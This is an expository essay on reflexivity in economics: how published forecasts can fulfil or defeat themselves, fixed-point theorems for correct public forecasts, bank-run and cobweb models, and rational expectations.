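# Reflexivity in economics: what happens to economic regularities when people learn of them

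## What reflexivity means

Economists look for regularities, which are relationships between economic quantities that have held in past data, whatever their cause. For instance, farmers tend to plant more of a crop after a year when its price was high. The people whose behaviour produces a regularity may behave differently once they read about it. Reflexivity means that an economic outcome depends on what people believe about it, including beliefs taken from economics. Some authors prefer the word "reactivity".

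The best-known example is the bank run in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). A false rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, an invented but typical American bank of 1932, is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, and as the queue lengthens, more depositors join it to rescue their savings. Within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton, a sociologist, called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and noted that whoever started the rumour could now cite the bank's failure as proof that they had been right all along.

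In the opposite case, people's response to a forecast makes it false. The philosopher Roger Buck gave an example in 1963, which Harel (2026) quotes in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it, and use so much of their land for other purposes that the glut never comes. The price may even rise a little. The forecast would have been correct if the economist had kept it private.

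A forecast is private if the people it concerns don't know about it, and public if they have heard it and may act on it. A public forecast is self-defeating if it becomes false because people believe it and act on it, and self-fulfilling if it becomes true for that reason. In both stories, the forecast affects the outcome through expectations, meaning what people believe about the future value of some quantity or about what others will do. The bank story also involves equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to act differently given what everyone else is doing. On Tuesday the depositors were in one equilibrium, leaving their money in the bank because everyone else did, and the run moved them to another.

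### The loop in four steps

Both stories follow the same course:

1. Someone finds a regularity, or thinks they have.
2. The people whose actions produce the outcome learn of it.
3. They change what they do.
4. The regularity weakens, strengthens or survives.

A self-fulfilling loop can start from a false claim. In Merton's example, the bank was sound when the rumour of its insolvency began, but it failed because depositors believed the rumour and withdrew their money. A self-defeating loop, however, must start from a claim that would have held if people had not heard it.

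At step two, publishing a forecast is not always enough, since, as Harel points out, nobody reacts if nobody believes it. Publication is not strictly necessary either, because growers who trust a published theory of wheat prices can work out next year's price for themselves.

Step three requires a motive and the means and time to act on it. Growers who read the forecast after sowing can do little about it. The reaction must also be large enough to affect the outcome. One small farm that switches to barley does not move the price of wheat, but a central bank may be large enough to move an interest rate alone.

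The last step depends on whether the changed behaviour affects the outcome. Harel gives the example of the snow leopard, which many scientists expected some decades ago to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted on the warning, the population stabilised, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its endangered list. The theory behind that forecast came from zoology, so Merton was too quick to conclude, from contrasting the bank with Halley's comet, that the pattern is peculiar to human affairs. The comet's orbit is the same whatever astronomers predict because nobody can reach it. People's responses to a forecast can change economic outcomes, because those outcomes consist largely of what people do.

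In the wheat story, the forecast fails, but the relationship between the size of the harvest and the price still holds. The price stays up because the harvest is smaller. The regularity that breaks is the one between the growers' usual planting and the price that follows, which had held only as long as they planted without knowing the forecast. Much of the argument about reflexivity in economics depends on telling these two kinds of relationship apart.

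Some regularities survive even though everyone knows of them. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of driving on the left in Britain. Each driver keeps left because the others do, and every driver understands this. Biggs would not call it a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term he reserves for cases where at least some of those involved misread the cause, as depositors do when a false rumour starts a bank run and they conclude that the bank was unsound from the start. But understanding the cause does not always protect people from its effects. A depositor who knows that the rumour is false still loses money by standing at the back of the queue.

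Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, calls a relationship fragile if nobody can predict when it will hold, and argues that reflexive relationships need not be fragile. His clearest example is dog breeding. Over perhaps 15,000 years, people's ideas of what a dog should be have changed what dogs are, yet breeders can predict the rough effect of a cross quite reliably. The example comes from outside economics, and it shows only that a relationship can be reflexive without being fragile. How common such relationships are in economics is an empirical question.

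### Which way the outcome moves

Whether a shared expectation makes the expected outcome more or less likely depends largely on whether people want to do what others do or the opposite. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, builds a model with two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like a driver who avoids the road that everyone is expected to take. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like a depositor in a bank run. Expectations are self-defeating when everyone is a hermit. If all drivers expect a jam on the main road, they avoid it and the road is empty. Among trackers, expectations are self-fulfilling. Wheat growers are hermits, since planting wheat pays best when other growers have given it up.

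People have different stakes in what happens, so one forecast can set off both self-fulfilling and self-defeating reactions. In *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, Patomäki gives the example of a credible forecast that inflation will rise. Workers ask for higher wages and firms raise their prices, which pushes inflation up, while the government and the central bank take measures to bring it down. The effect on accuracy also depends on how precise the forecast is. If the wage and price increases have the stronger effect, a forecast that inflation will rise becomes more likely to be right, but a forecast of exactly 4 per cent may become less accurate because inflation can overshoot that figure.

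### Reacting to results and reacting to being studied

People also change their behaviour merely because someone is observing them, and this is a separate matter. Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024), in *Reactivity in the human sciences*, distinguish two points at which a science can affect the people it studies. One is the collection of data, as when an interviewee says what she thinks the researcher wants to hear. Social scientists often call this the Hawthorne effect. The other is the uptake of results, when people act on a prediction, a model or a category that scientists have produced. (The philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effects", in which people respond to being classified, belong here.)

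A grower who exaggerates her planting plans to a government surveyor distorts the survey but not the harvest, and better survey methods can deal with the error. If she instead reads the forecast and plants barley instead of wheat, she changes the harvest itself. Better survey methods don't help in that case, because the data are accurate and the economy has changed.

### The early history

Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist, raised the problem in 1928 as an objection to economic forecasting. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes the regress that first persuaded people that correct public forecasts might be impossible. The forecaster corrects the forecast for people's reaction, people react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani had used a fixed-point theorem in 1954 to argue that, under certain conditions, there is a forecast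 that stays correct after people react to it. Merton wrote about "suicidal" prophecies in 1936 and self-fulfilling ones in 1948, starting from a dictum of the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." In 1957, Karl Popper named a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king in Greek legend who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it, and considered whether it threatened exact prediction in social science. Ernest Nagel wrote in 1961 that no adequate social theory could ignore how knowledge of a social pattern changes it. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) quotes Popper and Nagel, and reports that other philosophers argued over the subject until the 1970s and then almost entirely dropped it.

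### The dispute over definition

Those philosophers disagreed about which forecasts count as "reflexive". George Romanos proposed in 1973 that a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it true or false. Kopec's *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (2011) drops wording as a separate element and distinguishes two strengths of reflexivity. A prediction is strongly reflexive if spreading it is enough to change whether it comes true, and weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event.

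Kopec introduces the weaker notion because chance enters into almost everything social scientists predict. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. Smith now needs all ten coins to win. The announcement almost certainly changes the winner, but it does not count as strongly reflexive, because either candidate could win with or without it.

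When a prediction is reflexive, its success may not be evidence for the theory behind it. Suppose an economist uses a worthless theory to predict that a sound bank will collapse, and publishing the prediction causes a run that is certain to bring the bank down. The collapse is no evidence for the theory. Kopec explains this using the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis. Here both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is also 1.

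When a prediction is weakly reflexive, its success can be weaker evidence for the hypothesis behind it, or even evidence against it. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who toss coins to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and, on that basis, predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false, so a win for X gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If the voters hear the prediction and B reacts by voting for X outright, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the ratio falls to 2. In another version, A votes first and openly. B and C toss their coins as before if A chooses X, but both vote for X if A does not. The probabilities are then 3/4 and 1, so the ratio is 3/4 and a win for X is evidence against the hypothesis, even though the analyst predicted it correctly.

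Buck, writing ten years before Romanos, required more than a causal link between spreading a prediction and its truth. In Harel's summary, Buck counts a prediction as reflexive only if it would have had the opposite truth value had its publicity been different. That publicity must also have been necessary for people to form the beliefs that led them to act. A further condition is that people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have if they had heard it. Finally, Buck required something about the publicity or its effects to be abnormal or unexpected.

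Harel's best argument for including belief in the definition is the example of a scholar who predicts how many articles a group of journals will publish. The prediction would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes it as an article in one of those journals, which makes it true. On Romanos's definition this is a self-fulfilling prediction, although nobody has believed it or reacted to it. For economics, Buck's requirement of belief seems right, because the wheat forecast is interesting only because growers believe it.

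Harel goes on to say that no forecast is reflexive by itself. Reflexivity is a relation between a theory, the forecasts that follow from it, and the people who react. A theory is self-defeating, for a given group of people, under four conditions:

1. An earlier forecast from the theory was true, and a later forecast of the same quantity is false.
2. At the later time, the people in question believe the later forecast.
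3. Their belief explains why they react as they do.
4. Their reaction is enough to make the later forecast false.

The conditions for a self-fulfilling theory are the same, except that "true" and "false" are swapped in the first and last. The wheat theory is self-defeating. The economist first tests it unpublished and finds that its forecasts come true. After publication, growers believe the theory, infer that the price will be low and plant less, so the price ends up above the forecast.

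This account is attractive because anyone with the data can compare a theory's record before and after people came to believe it. Buck's definition instead depends on what would have happened if the forecast had stayed private, which Harel holds nobody can ever verify. The comparison is useful but shows less than Harel suggests, because a drought in the second year would also leave the price above the forecast. Only the fourth condition rules out the drought, and establishing it requires working out what the price would have been without the growers' reaction, which is Buck's question again. That question can sometimes be answered. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers change the beliefs of a randomly chosen group and compare its results with those of a control group. Harel's conditions also exclude Merton's bank, since the rumour did not come from a theory and had no earlier record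 to compare.

Lowe objects to any definition based on whether a prediction becomes true, or more likely to be true. He imagines an experiment in which theory predicts that people will contribute nothing to a common fund. Those who have heard the prediction contribute 20 per cent of their money, and the rest contribute about 50 per cent. The prediction is false for both groups and was never likely to be exactly right, but hearing it moves contributions much closer to zero. Most economic forecasts are also numbers that are hardly ever exactly right, so the useful thing to know is how far, and in which direction, each figure a forecaster might publish would move the outcome.

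## When a published forecast can still come true

Suppose the price of wheat at harvest is 12 − 0.5P, where P is the price growers expect when they sow. When growers expect a higher price, they plant more, which lowers the price at harvest. If they all expect 10, the price will be 7. An economist who knows the formula and growers' expectations can correctly forecast 7 in private. But if the economist publishes that forecast and growers believe it, they plant less and the price is 8.5.

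If the economist publishes 8, the price is 12 − 4 = 8, so the forecast comes true. Any other forecast is wrong, and replacing it with the price it produces gives another wrong forecast. Publishing 8.5 would produce a price of 7.75, and publishing 7.75 would produce 8.125. Morgenstern's objection rests on this regress.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani worked out general conditions under which a forecast can be published and still come true. Herbert Simon published a version of the result for elections the same year. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek.

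### The theorem

The reaction function R gives the actual outcome for each possible public forecast P. In the wheat market, R(P) = 12 − 0.5P. A forecast P comes true after people react to it if R(P) = P, and such a P is called a fixed point.

Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one fixed point exists if the quantity is bounded and R is continuous. That is, the quantity has a lowest possible value k and a highest possible value K, and a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

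For a single quantity, a drawing is enough to prove this. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits the drawing to Simon:

1. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from k to K. On the 45-degree line from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast.
2. Mark the outcome of the lowest forecast, k, on the left edge. No outcome can be lower than k, so this point lies on or above the 45-degree line.
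3. Mark the outcome of the highest forecast, K, on the right edge. No outcome can be higher than K, so this point lies on or below the line.
4. Join the two points without lifting the pen. Whatever the shape of the curve, it must touch the 45-degree line somewhere, and there R(P) = P.

With two or more quantities, such as the prices of wheat and barley, there is no single curve to draw. Grunberg and Modigliani relied on a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which covers any number of dimensions. Under this theorem, if a continuous rule sends every point of a solid block to some point of the same block, at least one point stays where it was.

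The theorem requires bounds as well as continuity. Suppose firms always raise their prices by one percentage point more than the inflation forecast. Then R(P) = P + 1, which never meets the 45-degree line, so no forecast comes true. If inflation could not go above 100 per cent, the only forecast that would come true would be 100 per cent. The forecast that the theorem guarantees may therefore describe an outcome nobody wants.

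The theorem does refute the claim that people's reactions make correct public forecasting impossible in principle. Buck accepted this but thought the forecaster had to catch up with the growers through a series of corrections, each smaller than the last. *Reflexive Prediction* calls this a tempting mistake. In the wheat market above, the corrections do close in on 8. If the price were 20 − 1.5P instead, a forecaster who started at 10 would correct it to 5, then 12.5, then 1.25, moving further away each time. Yet 8 would still come true, since 20 − 12 = 8. The forecaster can solve the equation before publishing anything. (Whether growers left to themselves would ever arrive at 8 is a separate question.)

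### Simon's election

A published poll can lead some voters to switch to the candidate who is ahead, called a bandwagon effect, or to the one who is behind, called an underdog effect.

Suppose a candidate would win 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but a strong underdog effect makes her lose 1.5 points for every point by which her forecast share exceeds 50. If a pollster publishes 52 per cent, she loses three points and is defeated with 49 per cent. If the pollster publishes 50.8 per cent, she loses 1.2 points and gets exactly 50.8 per cent. With a mild bandwagon effect instead, in which she gains 0.2 points for every forecast point above 50, publishing 52 per cent would give her 52.4 per cent, and the forecast that comes true is 52.5 per cent.

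In both cases, the true forecast names the candidate who would have won anyway. More generally, at least one true forecast does so if R is continuous and a forecast of an exact tie has no effect on voters. At a forecast of 50 the outcome is then 52, which is above the 45-degree line, and at a forecast of 100 the outcome cannot be above the line, so the curve must meet the line between 50 and 100. A pollster who knows how voters react can therefore publish a true forecast without changing the winner, though other true forecasts may change it.

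### How far people believe the forecast

So far every grower has believed the economist. Suppose half of them ignore the forecast and go on expecting 10. The average expected price is then 0.5P + 5, and the price at harvest is 12 − 0.5(0.5P + 5), or 9.5 − 0.25P. The forecast that comes true is now 7.6. If the economist publishes 8, thinking that everyone will believe it, the price will be 7.5.

If a share s of growers believe the forecast, the true forecast is (7 + 5s)/(1 + 0.5s), which rises from 7 when no growers believe it to 8 when they all do. Palacio-Vera makes the same point about Grunberg and Modigliani's own model, in which suppliers of a commodity react to a forecast of its price. Each degree of belief has its own true forecast, so the forecaster needs to know the degree of belief as well as the rest of the model. Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never find the true forecast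 even if it exists.

Grunberg and Modigliani answered this by assuming that a correct private forecast was possible. They argued that anyone able to make one must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and so could also know how people would react to a public forecast. But the private forecast of 7 requires much less knowledge than the public forecast of 8. To make the private forecast, the economist has to know what growers do when they expect 10, as they always have. The public forecast requires knowing what they would do if they expected 8, which may never have happened, and how many of them would believe the economist. An economist with an excellent record of private forecasts could easily know neither of these things.

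A forecaster who misjudges how much people will believe a forecast can still make a smaller error than one who ignores their reaction. In the example, publishing 8 on a wrong guess about belief gives an error of 0.5, while publishing the private forecast of 7 would give a price of 7.75 and an error of 0.75.

### When several forecasts would come true

The curve may also meet the 45-degree line more than once. If a forecast that 5 per cent of depositors will withdraw their money leads 5 per cent to do so, and a forecast of 95 per cent leads 95 per cent to do so, either forecast would come true if published.

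The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of this situation in 1983. Banks lend for long periods but let depositors withdraw at any time. In a simplified version with invented figures, 100 people deposit 1 each. The bank invests the money in projects that will be worth 2 for every 1 invested after two years, but only 1 if the bank ends them after one year. Anyone may withdraw 1.2 after the first year. Five depositors will need cash then whatever happens, and another five will be abroad and unable to withdraw.

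If only the first five withdraw, the bank pays out 6 and leaves 94 invested. That grows to 188, or about 1.98 for each of the 95 who waited, which is clearly better than the 1.2 they would get by withdrawing. But if 95 people try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying 83 of them, and those who waited get nothing. A depositor who expects this should try to withdraw as early as possible.

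Waiting pays less than 1.2 once withdrawals reach 67. If depositors believe a forecast of 66 or fewer withdrawals, there will be 5, and if they believe a forecast of 67 or more, there will be 95. A believed forecast therefore comes true only if it is 5 or 95, and forecasts of 30 or 80, for example, would be false. The bank's loans are the same in both outcomes, so an analyst could not tell from the accounts which one to expect.

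Diamond and Dybvig used their model to argue for deposit insurance. If the government guarantees deposits, a depositor who expects a run loses nothing by waiting, so even a forecast of 95 withdrawals leads to only 5. The guarantee removes the bad fixed point and may never cost the government anything.

In a more extreme case, from Palacio-Vera's model, everyone is a tracker, doing what they expect others to do. R then lies along the 45-degree line, and every forecast that people fully believe comes true. A private forecast is generally impossible in this case, because the outcome depends on expectations that can shift without warning. Grunberg and Modigliani started from the opposite situation, in which a private forecast was possible and a public one was in doubt.

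Paying forecasters for accuracy does not always give them a reason to publish a fixed point either. A "proper" scoring rule pays forecasters so that they do best by stating the probability they believe, provided the forecast does not affect the event. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* shows that when the forecast does affect the event, every strictly proper rule rewards dishonesty for some reaction function. Suppose that publishing a 50 per cent chance of a bank run leaves the chance at 50 per cent, while publishing 80 per cent makes a run certain. Under a rule that penalises the square of the error, the honest forecast of 50 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.25, while the forecast of 80 per cent has a penalty of only 0.04. The analyst therefore does better by publishing 80 per cent and causing the run.

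### When no forecast would come true

Suppose the wheat price will be 9 if the published forecast is below 8, and 7 otherwise. Then no published forecast can come true. On a graph of price against forecast, the curve drops at 8 from above the 45-degree line, where price equals forecast, to below it without touching it.

This could happen if every grower broke even at exactly 8, so that nobody would plant after a forecast of 7.99 but everybody would after a forecast of 8. But break-even prices differ between farms. If they were spread evenly between 7.9 and 8.1, and the price fell in proportion to planting, half the growers would plant after a forecast of 8 and the price would be 8. Small differences between people can make their combined response to a forecast steep but continuous, so that some forecast still comes true.

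Only a downward jump can remove every fixed point. R starts on or above the 45-degree line, and an upward jump leaves it above the line, so it still has to come down to the line later. The bank example therefore still has a true forecast, despite the jump from 5 to 95 withdrawals. A true forecast may not exist when a higher forecast makes the outcome drop sharply, as can happen with wheat growers, drivers choosing a road, or voters who favour the underdog.

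Harel collects several reasons to think that reactions are often discontinuous even when they are predictable and nobody is trying to falsify the forecast. He calls these "weak" reactions. One reason is that votes come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only 11 values, so R cannot be continuous. Another is that people read a forecast of 42.8752 per cent as 43. In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow similarly objected to Simon that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices.

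Barrow is right about the proof, but continuity is only a sufficient condition, so a true forecast can exist without it. If a candidate in the ten-voter town gets six votes whatever the pollster publishes, then a forecast of six is true. And when whole numbers rule out a true forecast, the error may be tiny. Suppose forecasts of five votes or fewer produce six votes, and forecasts of six or more produce five. The best available forecasts are then wrong by one vote. In a town of ten that is the difference between a win and a tie, but in a country of ten million voters a forecast that close would be extremely accurate.

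A more serious problem for Simon's argument is that voters may care mainly about who is ahead. If a candidate's supporters stay at home when they hear she will win, she might get 48 per cent of the vote after a forecast of 50.1 per cent, but 52 per cent after a forecast of 49.9. This four-point gap does not shrink as the electorate grows.

Harel's example for prices comes from Henshel's *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (1995). Shops charge $39.99 instead of $40 because they believe that many customers refuse to pay $40. If they are right, sales drop sharply at $40. Harel infers that R cannot be continuous when the forecast is of a price, but this does not follow. Henshel's jump is in how much people buy at the price they see in the shop, whereas R describes how the price responds to a forecast. Suppose crop growers plant a little more each time the forecast price rises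 a little. Over a range of harvests, the price stays at about $40, because a cent less would bring in too many buyers and a cent more would drive too many away. The price still changes gradually with the harvest, and so with the forecast. The example would count against continuity if people reacted quite differently to a *forecast* of $40 than to one of $39.99, which may sometimes happen, but shop prices are not evidence that it does.

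Henshel also objects, more broadly, that the theorem may be logically sound yet apply to nothing real. Taken literally, this is hard to deny, since money comes in cents and votes in whole numbers. But a forecaster rarely needs R(P) to equal P exactly. If the reaction is gradual apart from rounding, some forecast will come very close, which is enough for a forecast of the wheat price. The objection holds only where jumps are large and downward, and neither Henshel's shops nor Harel's ten voters show that such jumps are common.

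Even with a large jump, forecasts can be accurate in a weaker sense. In the market where no forecast is true, an economist could publish 7.99 in half of all years and 8 in the other half. The price would be 9 after the first forecast and 7 after the second, so the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average but wrong by about 1 every year. Growers who kept records would soon notice that a forecast of 7.99 was always followed by a price of 9. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* studies a statistical kind of accuracy without assuming that R is smooth. It also examines how to compute forecasts, whereas the 1954 theorem established only that they exist.

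### Reactions nobody can foresee

Some people react to a forecast by inventing something new. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a technology that can. Harel calls such reactions "strong" and argues that they always make a true public forecast impossible, because nobody can define R in advance. He draws on the economist Bruno Frey, who wrote in 2018 that innovative reactions are unpredictable by definition, since people would otherwise have used them already.

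The same could happen in the wheat market. Growers who hear that a glut is coming might find a new use for wheat that the economist could not have learned about from any record of past planting. Harel admits that inventions can upset private forecasts too. His narrower claim, that a forecast can prompt an invention that would otherwise have been very unlikely, seems right. But "always impossible" is too strong. Each forecast the economist might publish may still have a definite but unknown outcome, and one of those forecasts may come true, although the economist can no longer work out which one.

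### People who want the forecast to fail

Harel calls a reaction "vicious" if people aim to make the forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this case to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show their coin before the other chooses, and they acknowledged that a correct public forecast is then impossible.

Harel describes a game in two stages. A scientist publishes a forecast P, and then an agent who controls the outcome chooses its value, v. The scientist gets 1 if v = P, and the agent gets 1 otherwise, so the agent always chooses a value other than P. R then has no fixed point. If the outcome is bounded and can take any value in between, R must therefore jump, because the agent has to choose an outcome above the lowest possible forecast and below the highest, and the outcome must switch from above the forecast to below it without ever equalling it.

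Grunberg and Modigliani thought the case had no practical importance. Harel disagrees, and imagines wheat growers who think the price set by a government economist is too low. The economist's supply forecasts have been accurate in the past, so nobody takes the growers' complaint seriously. The growers deliberately produce less than the forecast, accept lower profits for a season, and point to the shortage as proof that the price must rise. Shortages often follow government price caps, and Harel suggests that firms may respond to the caps in the same way.

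The evidence for this is thin. A cap that makes a product less profitable gives firms an ordinary reason to produce less, even if they have no wish to discredit anyone. Harel accepts that other explanations are possible and that firms would hide such a plan. The plan is also harder to carry out in a market with many sellers. Each of a thousand growers would bear the full cost of holding back wheat but gain only a small share of the benefit, so each would prefer to leave it to the rest. A monopolist or a well-organised cartel does not have that problem. Grunberg and Modigliani were probably right about markets with many small sellers, but too quick to dismiss markets with one or two large ones.

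### Forecasts that give information away

A correct forecast can also fail to exist because of what people learn from it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) examines Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of exchange, where people trade many goods under uncertainty. Jordan required only that the forecast be statistically correct, meaning right about the probabilities. He found that such a forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

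In 1977, the economist David Kreps published a counterexample that shows one way this can happen. In a simplified version, some traders know whether this year's harvest has failed and others do not. The price of stored wheat is 10 in a good year. In a bad year, the informed traders buy, and if they act alone the price rises to 11. The others would sell if they knew the harvest had failed, because they would need the cash, and their selling would bring the price back to exactly 10.

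Suppose an economist publishes a forecast that the price will be 10 in good years and 11 in bad ones. Traders who see the price reach 11 infer that the harvest has failed and sell, and the price falls to 10. If the economist instead forecasts 10 in both kinds of year, the uninformed traders can infer nothing from the price, so they don't sell, and the price in a bad year is 11. Both forecasts fail, again because of a jump. Traders can infer nothing about the harvest if the price is the same in good and bad years, but they can tell the two apart if it differs by even one cent.

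The example depends on the two effects cancelling exactly. If the selling offset only 0.9 of the rise, the price would be 10.1 in bad years, and a forecast of 10 and 10.1 would come true. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Allen and Jordan, 1998) reviews proofs that, under some further conditions, almost all smooth economies have an equilibrium in which prices reveal everything the informed traders know. Jordan's 1980 result therefore shows that an ordinary-looking model can have no true forecast, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets.

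Nobody in these later models has to publish a forecast. Traders work out for themselves how prices depend on events, and the theory assumes rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts agree on average with those of the correct economic model. The economist John Muth introduced the term in 1961, but *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* points out that Grunberg and Modigliani had already asked seven years earlier whether such expectations could exist. In the wheat market, growers with rational expectations would expect a price of 8 without an economist telling them.

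## Whether people's expectations settle on the true forecast

In the wheat market where the price is 12 − 0.5P, a forecast of 8 comes true if every grower believes it. But growers may never come to expect 8 if no economist gives them the figure. They might keep expecting 10, or alternate between expecting high and low prices.

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". On this account, growers already expect 8. An expectation that matches the theory's prediction is a fixed point, so assuming rational expectations means assuming that people start at one. For Grunberg and Modigliani's problem, Muth concluded that a public forecast has no substantial effect unless it uses inside information. An economist who publishes 8 tells growers only what they already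 expect, so the theory remains true after they learn of it.

In Muth's account, some farmers may expect 6 and others 10, as long as the average is about right and their errors are not strongly correlated. He did not suppose that farmers solve equations, agree with each other or foresee the weather.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that people can profit from correcting wrong expectations. Suppose growers and merchants keep expecting a price of 10 while the actual price is 7 every year. Anyone who knew this could promise in spring to deliver wheat at 9, which looks cheap to a merchant who expects 10, and then buy the wheat for 7 at harvest. Muth pointed out that economists with better forecasts than the market could also run a firm or sell their forecasts to existing ones. These opportunities disappear only when the average expectation matches the theory. If Muth is right, self-defeating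 forecasts like the one about the wheat glut should be rare, because they require growers to have overlooked something they would have profited from knowing.

Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, accepts the profit argument's premise that everyone gains by forecasting correctly, but points out that the correct forecast depends on what others forecast, including their mistakes. If all the other growers expect 10, the price will be 7, and a grower who has read the theory and expects 8 will be wrong.

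### Theories that survive being known

The same problem had already come up in game theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), Oskar Morgenstern, who had raised the objection to economic forecasting in 1928, and the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a complete theory of how to play that every player accepts. Each player must then assume that the opponent also knows the theory and can work out what it recommends to everyone. The recommendations must still be sound when players know each other's.

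For instance, suppose two players each put down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. "Always play heads" is bad advice once the opponent has read it, but "toss the coin" still works because even an opponent who knows about the toss can't tell how the coin will land.

John Nash later generalised the idea. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. Guesnerie notes that rational expectations in the wheat market are a Nash equilibrium, since a grower who knows that the others expect 8 should also expect 8. But the definition takes as given that the others already follow the theory. It provides no reason for them to start, and where there are two equilibria, as in the bank example, it does not determine which one people will reach.

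### The cobweb model

Before Muth, economists often assumed that growers expect last year's price. Under that assumption, prices in the first market follow the same path as a forecaster's repeated corrections and approach 8. The market where the price is 20 − 1.5P has the same equilibrium, but prices there move further from it every year. A price of 7 leads to 9.5, then 5.75, then 11.375.

The slope of the reaction function explains the difference. If R(P) = a + bP, the fixed point is P* = a/(1 − b), and

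R(P) − P* = b(P − P*).

The gap between the expected price and the equilibrium is therefore multiplied by b each year. It shrinks if b is between −1 and 1, and grows if b is below −1 or above 1. When R is a curve, its slope at the fixed point determines whether small gaps shrink.

Economists call this the cobweb model because the path of prices looks like a web on a supply and demand diagram. According to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023), three economists published it in 1930, apparently independently, and Nicholas Kaldor named it in 1934. In the model, the size of b is the response of supply to price divided by the response of demand. Prices settle if growers react less to a change in price than consumers do.

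One of the three, the Italian economist Umberto Ricci, applied the model to American potatoes. Henry Moore had estimated supply and demand for them in 1925 and believed the market would return to equilibrium after a disturbance. In Moore's estimates, a one-unit rise in price lowered demand by 0.702 units and raised the next year's supply by 0.801. That makes b about −1.14, so each swing would be 14 per cent larger than the last. Ricci wrote that potatoes were "at the mercy of the tragic fate of a growing disequilibrium". He also showed that a slightly different supply curve would make the swings die away, which suggests that neither conclusion deserved much confidence.

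Swings cannot grow forever in a real market. Norman Buchanan argued in 1939 that growers' losses would exceed their profits, so they could not carry on. Growers might also react more cautiously. In Marc Nerlove's 1958 model, they correct their expectation by only a fraction c of their last error, which multiplies the gap by 1 − c(1 − b) instead of b. In the unstable market above, growers who start at 7 and correct half of each error will expect 8.25 the next year and 7.94 the year after. Nerlove's estimates for the United States between 1909 and 1932 implied that the cotton and corn markets were stable, but that the wheat market was unstable even with this correction.

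Muth objected that growers in the cobweb model never learn from experience, since they expect a high price in the years when it will be low. In surveys, firms' expectations usually moved in the same direction as actual prices, though by less. Under the cobweb model, they should have moved in opposite directions. Pig and cattle prices did move in cycles, but the cycles were longer than the model allowed. For the model to fit, cattle would have needed five to seven years to reach the market. Random shocks can also produce fairly regular cycles even if farmers make no systematic mistakes. This is strong evidence against the idea that growers simply expect last year's price again. It is weaker evidence that their expectations are at the fixed point, because the expectations of people who learn slowly could also move in the right direction but not far enough.

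K. W. Rothschild added published forecasts to the cobweb model in 1964. In Palacio-Vera's summary, the price converges to equilibrium if the slope condition holds and the published forecast is exactly right. If the forecast is wrong, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether people believe the forecast fully or only in part. In the first wheat market, suppose an economist publishes a forecast of 7 every year, and half the growers believe it while the rest expect last year's price. The price settles at 8.2 instead of the equilibrium because the economist repeats the same error every year, whereas growers' errors would normally die away.

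### When people copy each other

In Palacio-Vera's own model, people repeatedly choose between two actions, such as taking the main road or the back road. After each round, they correct their expectation of what others will do.

If every driver is a hermit and fully corrects the last error, traffic swings between the two roads forever. If they correct only part of it, the swings die down and traffic settles at a split that depends on the roads and no longer on what drivers first expected. Mixing in trackers, who copy others, also dampens the swings.

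A forecast of the final split will therefore come true eventually, even if drivers only half believe it. Grunberg and Modigliani had to assume that the forecaster knows how far people will believe the forecast, but here the forecaster does not need to know this. This works only where people face the same choice repeatedly, as drivers do, and can correct their expectations the next time. Voters who react to a poll have no second chance before the result.

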